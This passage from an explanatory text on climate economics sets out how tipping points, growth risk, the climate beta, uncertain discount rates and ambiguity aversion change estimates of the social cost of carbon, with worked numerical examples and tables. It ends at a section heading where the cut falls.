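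Growth risk also makes the future social cost of carbon random, because booms raise both emissions and the output exposed to damage. In 10,000 simulated paths, its median in 2100 is $286 and its mean is $357, with a tenth of paths below $127 and a tenth above $667. This spread matters for research that takes decades to produce results. A method of removing carbon from the air at $600 a ton would be worth using in more than a tenth of these paths, even though it costs far more than the median or mean social cost of carbon.

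### A tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system moves to a different state, usually one that is irreversible on any timescale relevant to policy. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet is an example. DSICE does not set a fixed temperature at which tipping occurs. It treats tipping as a random event that becomes more likely as the planet warms. The chance of tipping in a given year is

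p = 1 − e^(−λ(T − T₀))

where T is warming and T₀ is the warming below which tipping cannot happen. The benchmark value of λ is 0.0035. If warming stays two degrees above T₀, the chance of tipping is 0.7% in any one year and 50% over a century. Once tipping starts, damage grows in steps over an average of 50 years. The final loss is 2.3%, 5% or 7.7% of output, with equal probability.

| Version of the model | SCC in 2005 | Mean SCC in 2100 | 90th percentile in 2100 |
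|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, ψ = 0.5 | 37 | 180 | 180 |
| No risk, ψ = 1.5 | 94 | 389 | 389 |
| Growth risk | 61 | 357 | 667 |
| Tipping risk | 188 | 620 | 662 |
| Both risks | 124 | 461 | 844 |

(SCC is the social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton of carbon. The last three rows use ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10.)

The tipping point doubles the social cost of carbon, from $94 to $188, even though under the best policy it has only a 25% chance of occurring before 2150. Emission cuts reduce the risk of tipping, unlike growth risk, so more risk aversion always raises the social cost of carbon when tipping is the only risk. The size of the increase depends on the size of the loss. In one set of runs with rapid tipping, raising risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 10 increases the social cost of carbon from $128 to $132 if the final loss is 2.5% of output, and from $275 to $349 if it is 10%.

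Cai and colleagues also calculate the discount rate that would turn expected damages into the social cost of carbon if nobody cut emissions. It is 3.7% without the tipping point and 2.4% with it. At the lower rate, damage a century from now counts 3.5 times as much. They attribute the difference to tipping damage having little connection with short-run fluctuations in consumption, but this version of the model has no fluctuations apart from those caused by tipping. Insurance, which they also mention, is a better explanation because emission cuts are worth most in the futures that tipping has made poorer.

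Adding the separate effects of the two risks would give 94 − 33 + 94 = $155, but the model with both gives $124. Multiplying the effects comes closer in this benchmark. Growth risk cuts the figure by 35% and tipping doubles it, which together would give $122. This makes sense because tipping destroys a percentage of output, so a planner who puts more weight on slow growth also expects a smaller loss from tipping. With both risks in the model, greater risk aversion can again move the social cost of carbon either way, raising it at ψ = 0.5 and lowering it at ψ = 2 and in most cases at ψ = 1.5.

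### Five interacting tipping points

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek) adds five tipping points to a version of DSICE based on the 2013 DICE model. They are the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northward, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. The probabilities, including how much each event makes the others more or less likely, come from a survey of climate scientists. Adding the tipping points raises the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide.

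Cai later attributed the whole increase to the tipping points, but the study also changed the planner's preferences. Its results allow the two to be separated:

| Preferences | No tipping | Five tipping points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE: ψ = 0.69, γ = 1.45 | $15 | $28 | 1.9 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 0.67 | $36 | $104 | 2.9 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 3.07 (main case) | $36 | $116 | 3.2 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 10 | $36 | $146 | 4.1 |

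With DICE's own preferences, the tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by a factor of 1.9. Most of the remaining increase comes from the higher ψ, which gives more weight to distant damage. Raising risk aversion to its main-case value adds only $12.

The interactions also add little on average, raising the figure from $109 to $116, but their effect can be large along a particular path. If Greenland's ice sheet tips, the fresh water makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely, and the social cost of carbon jumps because that collapse is the most damaging event and is still avoidable. If the circulation then collapses, the cost drops sharply.

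The assumed losses have the weakest support. Each event eventually destroys between 5% and 15% of world output, and all five together destroy 38%. The three researchers call this the "most problematic and debatable part" of their calibration, since there are few estimates. Varying the losses and how fast they unfold gives a range of $50 to $166. Because the events are uncertain and slow, expected losses from tipping in the main case are only 0.5% of output in 2100 and 1.9% in 2200.

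### A much smaller estimate

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) found 21 studies that model tipping points with at least a simplified version of the physics. They combined the modules from these studies into one integrated assessment model with damages for each country. In this model, eight tipping points together raise the expected social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 per ton of carbon dioxide, an increase of 24.5%.

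| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane from the ocean floor | +13.1% |
| Carbon from thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |

Preferences explain only part of the gap between the two studies, since the five tipping points in DSICE add 87% even with DICE's preferences. The damage assumptions matter more. The two ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation appear in both studies, and in the table above these four tipping points add only 3.4% in total. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation is the most costly event in DSICE. In the model of Dietz and colleagues, a slowdown brings a small benefit because it reduces harmful warming in some countries. Their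 Amazon module includes only the carbon that the dying forest releases, about five years' worth of current emissions from fossil fuels and industry. They note that other costs could be considerable, but no study had estimated them.

Where evidence is missing, DSICE relies on judgment, while the combined model counts unquantified effects as zero. Dietz and colleagues therefore described the combined model's result as a "probable lower bound" in a 2022 reply to critics. That result is the better guide to what existing studies support, while the DSICE result shows how much the answer would change if each tipping event cost 5% to 15% of output.

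The smaller estimate also has a long upper tail. The median increase is 18.8%, but one run in 200 gives more than 132%. If η is 2, the mean increase rises to 58% but the median only to 22%, so a few extreme runs account for most of the change in the mean. If damage reduces the growth rate of income instead of its level, the increase is 87%, from a social cost of carbon already in the thousands of dollars. The published means leave out the most extreme 0.1% of runs, which makes them more stable but removes the runs that would matter most if the tail is fat.

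### The climate beta

Whether risk raises or lowers the social cost of carbon depends largely on whether damage is greatest in rich futures or in poor ones. Suppose future consumption is equally likely to be 100 or 50, and a ton of carbon dioxide does $2 of harm on average. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much in the poor future as in the rich one.

- If it does $2 of harm in both futures, the expected welfare loss is (2 × 1 + 2 × 4)/2 = 5, measured in dollars of the rich future.
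- If it does $3 of harm in the poor future and $1 in the rich one, the loss is 6.5.
- If it does $1 of harm in the poor future and $3 in the rich one, the loss is 3.5.

Economists measure this relationship with the climate beta, the percentage change in damage that goes with a 1% change in total consumption. When beta is negative, as in the second case, cutting emissions works as insurance. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler show in *The climate beta* (2015) that its sign depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the main unknown is technological progress, a richer world loses more to warming, and beta is positive. If the main unknowns are how strongly the climate responds to carbon and how harmful warming is, high damage makes people poorer, and beta is negative. They find a positive beta in the DICE model.

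A positive beta does not mean that uncertainty lowers the social cost of carbon. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021), in *The Risk-Adjusted Carbon Price*, derive an approximate formula for the social cost of carbon under risk and identify prudence, insurance and exposure effects. A simple case shows how effects of this kind combine. Let the logarithm of consumption be normal with standard deviation s, and let damage be proportional to consumption raised to the power b, the climate beta. Compared with a future in which consumption is certain to equal its median, uncertainty multiplies the value of the damage by

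e^(η²s²/2) × e^(b²s²/2) × e^(−ηbs²)

The first factor reflects prudence, because an uncertain future makes extra resources more valuable on average. The second reflects exposure, because damage that moves with the economy has a higher mean when growth is uncertain. The third is the insurance effect, which lowers the value if b is positive and raises it if b is negative. With η = 2, s = 0.5 and b = 1, the factors are 1.65, 1.13 and 0.61, and their product is 1.13. With b = −1, the third factor becomes 1.65 and the product is 3.1. The increase with b = 1 agrees in direction with DSICE, where growth risk raises the social cost of carbon from $37 to $39 when ψ = 0.5 and γ = 2, which is equivalent to standard utility with η = 2.

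The formula of van den Bremer and van der Ploeg also separates γ from ψ and allows for skewed distributions and for climate and economic shocks that occur together. Beta can also change over time. *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition* (Zhou and van der Ploeg, 2024) divides the economy into a carbon-intensive sector and a green one, each with its own productivity shocks. From about 2050 to 2150, while both sectors are important, decarbonization makes total consumption less volatile and so acts as insurance. The adjustment for climate risk peaks at more than 8%.

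### After a shock, and the cost of waiting

In DSICE, the social cost of carbon drops as soon as a tipping point is passed, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the resulting damage, even though most of it is still to come. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen find the same drop in *On current and future carbon prices in a risky world*. But the direction of the response depends on what the shock does. In the 2026 model by Barnett and colleagues, a shock reveals how steeply damage will rise with further warming. The annual chance of this shock grows from about 2% at 1.6°C of warming to a third at 1.9°C. After the shock, the planner typically cuts emissions by a further 10 to 12%, since every additional ton still adds to the damage. Spending on research into carbon-free technology responds much more than emissions do, and the size of its response varies widely with the damage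 curve revealed.

These models assume that governments adopt the best policy from the start. *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* (Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of waiting. Its stochastic model uses Epstein-Zin preferences and gives a best carbon price for 2025 of about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. To represent delay, the model holds the price at or near zero for a number of years and then lets it rise to its best level. A ten-year delay costs the equivalent of about 4% of consumption, or $3.6 trillion, for each year of delay. Carbon prices and emission cuts are higher after the delay than they would have been without it, but they cannot undo the losses.

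A price of about $63 a ton in 2025 would cut emissions by 30%, half the best rate, and avoid about two-thirds of the loss from doing nothing. This is mostly because the first cuts are the cheapest. If each ton avoided is worth $190, and the cost of avoiding one more ton rises smoothly from zero to $63 halfway to the best rate and $190 at the best rate, the first half of the cuts provides about 70% of the net benefit.

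## Discounting distant effects when future growth is uncertain

Economic growth affects both how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does and how much each dollar of that damage matters. According to *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2022), income per person in 2200 could be about $150,000 if growth averages 1% a year, or $5 million if it averages 3%. A fixed discount rate gives a dollar lost in 2200 the same present value in both cases. Economists therefore often let the rate depend on growth, and uncertainty about growth then changes the rate.

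### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula comes from a growth model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η is relative risk aversion, and δ is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which welfare is discounted only because it comes later. If δ is 1%, suffering a century from now counts 37% as much as the same suffering today, even if the people affected are no richer than we are.

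The rule follows from power utility. If consumption grows at rate g for t years, marginal utility falls to e^(−ηgt) of its present level. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), so an extra unit of consumption in year t is worth e^(−(δ+ηg)t) units today. If δ = 0, the only reason to discount is that people are expected to be richer. With η = 2 and g = 2%, the discount rate is then 4%, and $100 of harm a century away has a present value of $1.83.

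The growth term makes sense only for losses that extra income can make up for. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives a general rate of 3.5%, including 2 percentage points for growth. For health it gives 1.5%, on the argument that the growth term is not relevant there. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, shows how much the type of loss can matter. The example assumes that 2°C of warming would be as bad as losing 2% of consumption today. With δ = 0, η = 2 and 2% growth, people would give up 0.4% of present consumption to avoid 4°C of warming in 150 years if the damage is a fraction of consumption, but 7.5% if warming reduces welfare directly, for example through lost species or poor health.

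### How uncertainty about growth lowers the rate

Suppose that log consumption grows by g a year on average, with an independent normal shock each year of standard deviation σ. After t years it has risen by an amount with mean gt and variance σ²t. As in the first step of the dismal theorem, average marginal utility is then e^(−ηgt + η²σ²t/2) times its present level. With pure time preference included, the discount rate for a benefit of certain size is

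r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

The last term, called the precautionary term, lowers the rate because marginal utility rises more in a poor future than it falls in an equally likely rich one. With η = 2 and yearly shocks of 3%, it is only 0.18 percentage points, so the rate is 3.82% at every horizon. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, finds the same combination of volatility and risk aversion whenever rewards grow randomly.

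Now suppose instead that growth is steady but nobody knows its rate, which has a mean of g and a standard deviation of s. The variance of log consumption is then s²t², and

r(t) = δ + ηg − ½η²s²t

The precautionary term now grows with the horizon. The table uses δ = 0, η = 2, mean growth of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Years ahead | Discount rate | Present value of $100 | Present value at a constant 4% |
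|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4% | $100 | $100 |
| 50 | 3% | $22 | $14 |
| 100 | 2% | $14 | $1.83 |
| 200 | 0% | $100 | $0.03 |

Each rate is an average over the whole period from today, so the 0% rate at 200 years means that a benefit then is worth as much as the same benefit now, and seven times as much as the same benefit in 100 years.

The result at 200 years depends mostly on futures in which consumption shrinks by about 2% a year, to less than 2% of its present level. The chance of growth that low is about 1 in 30,000. At 100 years, the futures that matter most have growth near zero, and the chance of growth below zero is 2.3%. Replacing every negative growth rate with zero raises the discount rate at 100 years only from 2% to 2.4%, but raises the rate at 200 years from 0% to 1.5%. The fall in the discount rate over the first century is therefore much better supported than the fall over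 the second. If the standard deviation is itself unknown and has no upper limit, the discount factor can be infinite. This is a version of the dismal theorem, which *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) describes as a "cautionary tale".

Gollier (2016) finds the same pattern more generally. Uncertainty about the parameters of a random growth process does not change the value of short-term benefits, but it makes the discount rate for safe benefits decline with the horizon. Shocks that fade have a limited effect. If consumption followed the productivity process in DSICE, the precautionary term with η = 2 would rise from about 0.25 percentage points at short horizons to 0.5 at long ones and then level off.

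### Averaging discount factors instead of rates

A decade before these debates about climate tails, Weitzman derived a declining discount rate without a utility function in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He took uncertainty about future interest rates as given and argued that we should average discount factors (the present values of a future dollar) rather than the discount rates themselves.

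Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% forever or 5% forever, with equal odds. A dollar received in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today at 1% and 0.005 cents at 5%, for an average of 6.8 cents. At the average rate of 3%, it would be worth only 0.25 cents, so averaging the rates instead of the present values understates its worth by a factor of about 27. The certainty-equivalent discount rate is the single rate that gives the same present value as the average, here 1.35%.

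| Years ahead | Certainty-equivalent rate from today | Rate for one further year | Present value relative to a constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 3.8 |
| 200 | 1.35% | 1.0% | 27 |
| 400 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1,490 |

In the 5% scenario, distant benefits have almost no present value, so it barely affects how we compare one distant date with another. Both rate columns approach 1%, the lowest possible rate, but the rate for one further year gets close much sooner. Published schedules use both definitions of the rate, and a reader who confuses them will misstate how it declines.

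The certainty-equivalent rate declines with the horizon only if uncertainty about the rate persists. If the rate were 1% or 5% in each year independently, with equal probability, the certainty-equivalent rate would be 2.98% at every horizon. Weitzman argued that even if interest rates tend to return to some average, nobody knows what that average will be. In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Newell and Pizer (2000) fitted two models to two centuries of US interest rates, one in which rates wander without limit and one in which they return to a mean. They could not tell from the data which model was correct.

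This calculation is closely related to the precautionary term. If the uncertain rate is δ + ηg and g is normally distributed, averaging the discount factors gives exactly the formula for r(t) above. The rate in that example keeps falling and eventually becomes negative because a normal distribution has no lowest growth rate.

### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

Christian Gollier pointed out that one could just as well compound a project's cost forward as discount its benefit back. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to $7.39 at 1% and to $22,026 at 5%, for an average of $11,017. By this reasoning, a project that costs a dollar today must pay at least $11,017 in year 200, which corresponds to a rate of 4.65%. Under Weitzman's average, it would have to pay only $14.77. Gollier's rate also starts at 3% but rises with the horizon toward the highest possible rate.

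Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, traced the conflict to an omission in both methods, which treated a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario even though people are richer in some than in others. In their model, society decides on a small, safe project just before it learns the permanent return on capital, then chooses the best path of consumption for that return. The correct average weights each scenario by its probability times its marginal utility at the date to which we convert the money.

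With logarithmic utility (η = 1), people consume the same amount today whether the return turns out to be 1% or 5%. A dollar today is then equally valuable in both scenarios, and Weitzman's original formula is right. In year 200, however, people in the 5% scenario are 2,981 times as rich as in the 1% scenario, so each dollar matters 1/2,981 as much. With that weight, Gollier's average future value becomes

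(7.39 + 22,026/2,981) / (1 + 1/2,981) = 14.77

This is the same $14.77 that Weitzman's method requires.

Weitzman's formula also needs a correction for other utility functions. With η = 2 and δ = 0, people consume five times as much today if the return is 5% than if it is 1%, because they need to save less. An extra dollar today therefore adds 25 times as much utility in the 1% scenario, whose weight rises from 1/2 to 25/26. The certainty-equivalent rate starts at 1.15% instead of 3% and falls toward 1%. Gollier and Weitzman's result therefore supports a declining rate, but not the specific schedule that comes from averaging with unadjusted probabilities. The result also depends on returns differing permanently between scenarios and on the project's payoff being safe.

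### How uncertain long-run growth is

The one-point standard deviation in the first table is close to current estimates. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses income data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, with fluctuations shorter than about 15 years removed. It projects that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, with a 67% interval of 1.1 to 3.0%, which implies a standard deviation of about one point if the distribution is normal. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimates a standard deviation of 1.1 points for 2010 to 2100.

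The discount rate is sensitive to this standard deviation because the precautionary term depends on its square. With η = 2, the rate for a benefit a century away is 3.5% if the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, 2% if it is 1 point, and −0.5% if it is 1.5 points.

Persistence also matters, and Müller and colleagues' forecasts for different horizons give some evidence about it. Their 67% interval for average US growth is 0.6 to 2.7% over 50 years and 0.7 to 2.6% over 100 years. The two intervals would be equally wide if all the uncertainty concerned a permanent growth rate, while the 100-year interval would be about 30% narrower if the uncertainty came only from independent yearly shocks. The 100-year interval is about 10% narrower, so most of the uncertainty is long-lasting. With η = 2, these intervals imply a precautionary term of about 1.2 percentage points at 50 years and 1.9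 at 100 years.

However, this persistence comes partly from the modelers' assumptions. Müller and colleagues report that the data provide little information about how far the trend in global growth drifts, and their estimate hardly differs from the distribution they started with. They also tested their method by forecasting each country's position relative to the global trend using only data up to 1977. These forecasts were too optimistic, with about half of the countries ending up in the bottom quarter of their predicted ranges. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better.

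Calculations of the social cost of carbon often run to 2300. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, note that the growth projections used in these calculations have quite wide tails at such horizons. Newell and colleagues replace growth rates outside the range of historical experience or expert opinion, which affects less than 1% of the values in each tail. This could still greatly affect discount rates two centuries ahead, because those depend mostly on the lowest growth rates.

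### Linking the rate to each growth path

In many integrated assessment models the climate beta is close to 1, so damage is largest in the futures where people are richest and a dollar matters least. A declining schedule of certainty-equivalent rates cannot account for this, because it applies the same rate in every future. Newell and colleagues' rule keeps the connection:

1. Draw a path of economic growth.
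2. Calculate the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide along that path.
3. Discount the damage at δ + ηg, using the growth rates from the same path.
4. Repeat for many paths and average the present values.

Suppose a ton would do $1 of harm a century from now if incomes did not grow, and the harm rises in proportion to income. Growth will be 0%, 2% or 4% a year, each with equal probability. The last column uses δ = 0.8% and η = 1.53, the values that Newell and colleagues recommend for a near-term rate of 3%.

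| Growth | Harm in a century | Present value at a fixed 3% | Present value with the linked rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.05 | $0.45 |
| 2% | $7.39 | $0.37 | $0.16 |
| 4% | $54.60 | $2.72 | $0.05 |
| Average | $21.00 | $1.05 | $0.22 |

With a fixed discount rate, 87% of the average present value comes from the fastest-growth future, whereas with a discount rate linked to growth, the slowest-growth future contributes the most. If η were 1, growth would raise the harm and the discounting by the same percentage, so the present value would be the same in all three futures.

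It is a mistake to average the damages and the discount factors separately and then multiply the averages. In the example, this gives $3.30, 15 times the correct $0.22, because it applies the high discount factors of the poor futures to the large damages of the rich ones.

Newell and colleagues found the same effects in DICE, with 10,000 random growth paths and a near-term rate of 3%:

| Treatment of growth and discounting | Mean, per ton of CO₂ | Median |
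|---|---|---|
| Average growth, fixed 3% | $56 | $51 |
| Average growth, linked rate | $68 | $59 |
| Uncertain growth, fixed 3% | $136 | $50 |
| Uncertain growth, linked rate | $78 | $61 |

With a fixed discount rate, uncertainty about growth more than doubles the mean and barely changes the median. With a discount rate linked to growth, it adds $10 to the mean. Linking the rate to growth also narrows the 95% range from $15–$645 to $20–$220. Averaging damages and discount factors separately gives a mean of thousands of dollars. These runs did not include tipping points or other large climate risks, which could be worst in futures where people are poor.

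Newell and colleagues calibrated δ and η to interest rates. A higher η makes the certainty-equivalent rate fall faster with the horizon, so they chose the η that best reproduced the decline in a statistical model of interest rates, and adjusted δ to give the intended rate over the first ten years. For a near-term rate of 2%, this gives δ = 0.1% and η = 1.25. Other interest-rate models give η from 0.51 to 1.34, so the evidence on how fast the rate declines is fairly weak. This makes little difference in the DICE runs at 3%, where every calibrated η gives a mean between $65 and $78. The mean exceeds $100 only for η below 0.12 or above 1.85.

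The parameters also depend on which economy's growth the analyst uses. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) applies this approach to damages within one country. With a near-term rate of 2%, it uses δ = 0.41% and η = 1.02 for US growth, compared with 0.20% and 1.24 for global growth.

One can also express the link as a risk premium. With a climate beta of b, the correct rate for discounting *expected* damage under permanent growth uncertainty is

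δ + ηg − ½η²s²t + ηbs²t

With η = 2 and b = 1, the last two terms cancel, and the rate stays at 4% at every horizon. For a larger b, the rate rises with the horizon. Gollier (2014) also notes this possibility in *Discounting and Growth*. The expected damage must still include the extra harm in fast-growing futures. So the case for a declining rate is strong for a safe benefit but does not automatically apply to climate damage.

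Agencies that cannot simulate thousands of growth paths could use a simpler version of the same idea. *Stress discounting* (Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret, 2025) proposes valuing each project in two scenarios, business as usual and an unlikely catastrophe, each with its own Ramsey rate, and averaging the two values by probability. Suppose δ = 0, η = 2, and there is a 99% chance of 2% growth for a century and a 1% chance that consumption halves. A safe dollar, received in a century in either scenario, is worth 1.8 cents today under normal growth and $4 under the catastrophe, for an average of 5.8 cents. More than two-thirds of that average comes from the catastrophe, so a project that fails in a catastrophe is worth less than a third as much as a safe one. The paper applies the method to nuclear waste disposal. According to the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, a vast majority of professional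 economists in one survey wanted governments to stop using a single discount rate for all projects.

### The dispute over δ

Some economists set δ at or near zero on ethical grounds, because a person's birth date does not seem a good reason to give their welfare less weight. Others choose δ so that the Ramsey rule reproduces market interest rates. Nordhaus's DICE model used 1.5% when Weitzman wrote about additive damages. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts 22% as much as welfare today, and welfare two centuries from now counts 5% as much.

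Surveys have not resolved the dispute. Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 experts and found a mean value of 1.35 for η. Newell and colleagues read the survey as showing general agreement that 2% is an appropriate overall discount rate to consider. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) still calls the choice of rate unresolved, and describes an analysis that allows any rate in the range used in published studies.

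In 2001 Weitzman proposed treating the disagreement as uncertainty. If the rates that 2,160 economists recommended follow a gamma distribution, averaging their discount factors gives a rate at time t of

r(t) = α / (β + t)

where α/β is the mean recommendation and a wider spread makes β smaller. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the rate falls to 1.2% after a century and 0.7% after two. But this is appropriate only if the economists differ in their values. If they are all estimating the same fact, Freeman and Groom argued in 2015, the relevant spread is the standard error of their mean. With 2,160 independent answers that is only 0.06 points, and the rate after two centuries is still 3.99%.

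Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, extended the idea to the general public. They assigned values of δ and η to 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated a social cost of carbon for each. The mean is $31 per ton of carbon, 5.6 times the figure for someone with average preferences, while the median is only $7. Most of the difference comes from people with very low δ or η. The survey asked about one-year delays and small lotteries, and Dong and colleagues converted the answers by matching their range to that of Drupp's economists, so the size of the premium depends heavily on the conversion. Averaging across people is also a political choice, because it gives the most patient people far more influence than a vote would. Under majority rule, the median would be the more natural figure.

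Whether growth uncertainty matters more than δ depends on η and on how damage varies with income. Raising δ from 0 to 1.5% adds 1.5 percentage points to the discount rate at every horizon, while the effect of permanent growth uncertainty increases with time. The table shows how many years that uncertainty takes to offset the higher δ if the standard deviation of growth is one percentage point. The baseline for each kind of damage is a future in which growth is certain to equal its mean.

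| How damage varies with consumption | η = 2 | η = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (beta of −1) | 33 years | 59 years |
| Does not vary (beta of 0) | 75 years | 192 years |
| Rises in proportion (beta of 1) | 300 years | 4,800 years |

If damage is worst in poor futures, growth uncertainty comes to matter more than this difference in δ within a lifetime. If damage rises in proportion to output, as in DICE, the choice of δ matters more for nearly three centuries or longer.

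## Allowing for distrust of the probabilities

To average over growth rates, climate sensitivities or damage functions, a modeler has to give each possibility a probability. Often nobody can defend these probabilities, a situation economists call ambiguity. The modeler can use the best available guesses anyway or give extra weight to possibilities with bad outcomes. Economists have proposed several formulas for the second approach, and the estimated harm from warming may hardly change or may more than triple, depending on the formula and which probabilities it adjusts.

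### Ellsberg's urns

The modern debate began with two thought experiments. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked colleagues to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the chosen color is drawn. Most people did not mind which color they bet on, but for either color they preferred to draw from urn II. No set of probabilities justifies preferring urn II for both colors. Someone with that preference must think that red has less than a 50% chance in urn I and that black does too, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

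The second experiment uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet pays $100 on | Chance of winning | Expected payoff if black and yellow are equally likely | Lowest possible expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $33 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $67 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 | $67 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. The second pair of bets is the same as the first, with an extra $100 paid if the ball is yellow. This addition is the same for both bets, so it should not affect the choice under the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms of rational choice that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if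 they had a probability for every event and maximized expected utility.

Ellsberg reported that the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage, broke them and stood by their choices after reflection. The test was informal, but the participants understood the axioms and had time to reconsider, which makes the violations harder to dismiss as mistakes.

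Ellsberg attributed the choices to the quality of people's information: how much they have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. Ambiguity should be high where evidence is scarce or contradictory, and Ellsberg gave the results of research and development as an example. In a survey of the field, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world. However, in some experiments with losses instead of gains, most people preferred the ambiguous option. Because climate damage is a loss, these results weaken any direct argument from the urns to climate damage.

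### Four ways to combine the models

Suppose three climate models predict losses of 10, 20 and 60. Each figure is already an average over the risks within that model, and the analyst gives each model a weight of one-third. L denotes a model's loss and π its weight.

*Averaging* takes the expected loss as the sum of π·L, which is 30 here. It treats doubt about the models the same as any other risk, so it cannot produce the choices that most people made in Ellsberg's experiments.

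*The worst case.* Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a cautious person considers a whole set C of probability distributions, or priors, and values each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

value = minimum over P in C of E_P[u]

The last column of the table above applies this rule to the urn, and the results match the choices people usually make. In the three-model example, the worst case is a loss of 60. The answer no longer depends on the weights, only on which models the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a fourth model with a loss of 200, the answer becomes a loss of 200, however implausible that model is.

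*Smooth ambiguity aversion.* Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that keeps the weights. It transforms each model's expected loss with a function φ, averages the results and then reverses the transformation:

certainty-equivalent loss = φ⁻¹(sum of π·φ(L))

The certainty-equivalent loss is the sure loss that the rule treats as equally bad. If φ curves upward, large losses count for more than their weights. With φ(L) = L², for example, the certainty-equivalent loss is the square root of (100 + 400 + 3,600)/3, or 37. φ plays the same role across models as a utility function plays across outcomes. If φ is a straight line, the result is the plain average. Jensen and Traeger, in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, note that the worst-case rule is the limit as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite.

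*The penalized worst case.* Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from engineering. An imaginary opponent replaces the weights π with new weights q so as to make the expected loss as high as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from π:

maximum over q of [sum of q·L − ξ · sum of q·ln(q/π)]

The second sum is called relative entropy, and it is zero when q and π are the same. The parameter ξ sets the price of changing the weights, so a lower ξ means more aversion. The solution is

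q proportional to π·e^(L/ξ)

certainty-equivalent loss = ξ · ln(sum of π·e^(L/ξ))

With ξ = 20, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The three values of e^(L/20) are 1.65, 2.72 and 20.09.
2. Their average is 8.15, whose logarithm is 2.10. Multiplied by 20, this gives a certainty-equivalent loss of 42.
3. Dividing each value by the total of 24.45 gives adjusted weights of 7%, 11% and 82%.

With these weights the expected loss is 52, and the penalty of 10 brings it down to 42.

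| ξ | Certainty-equivalent loss | Adjusted weight on the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain average) | 30 | 33% |
| 100 | 32 | 44% |
| 50 | 35 | 55% |
| 20 | 42 | 82% |
| 10 | 49 | 98% |
| Near 0 (worst case) | 60 | 100% |

The smooth rule gives the same certainty-equivalent losses as the penalized version if φ(L) = e^(L/ξ). The penalized version can also adjust probabilities within a model, so analysts use it to allow for misspecification, the possibility that every model is wrong in some unknown way.

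In the exponential formula, ξ has the same units as the losses, so a value that is moderate in one problem can be extreme in another. If all three losses are ten times as large and ξ stays at 20, the certainty-equivalent loss is 578, close to the worst case of 600. The formula also fails for fat-tailed losses. If losses follow a power law without an upper limit, the average of e^(L/ξ) is infinite for every ξ, even when the average loss is finite. The analyst then has to cap the losses, and the answer depends on the cap, as it does in the dispute over Weitzman's dismal theorem.

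### Caution can favor a policy or count against it

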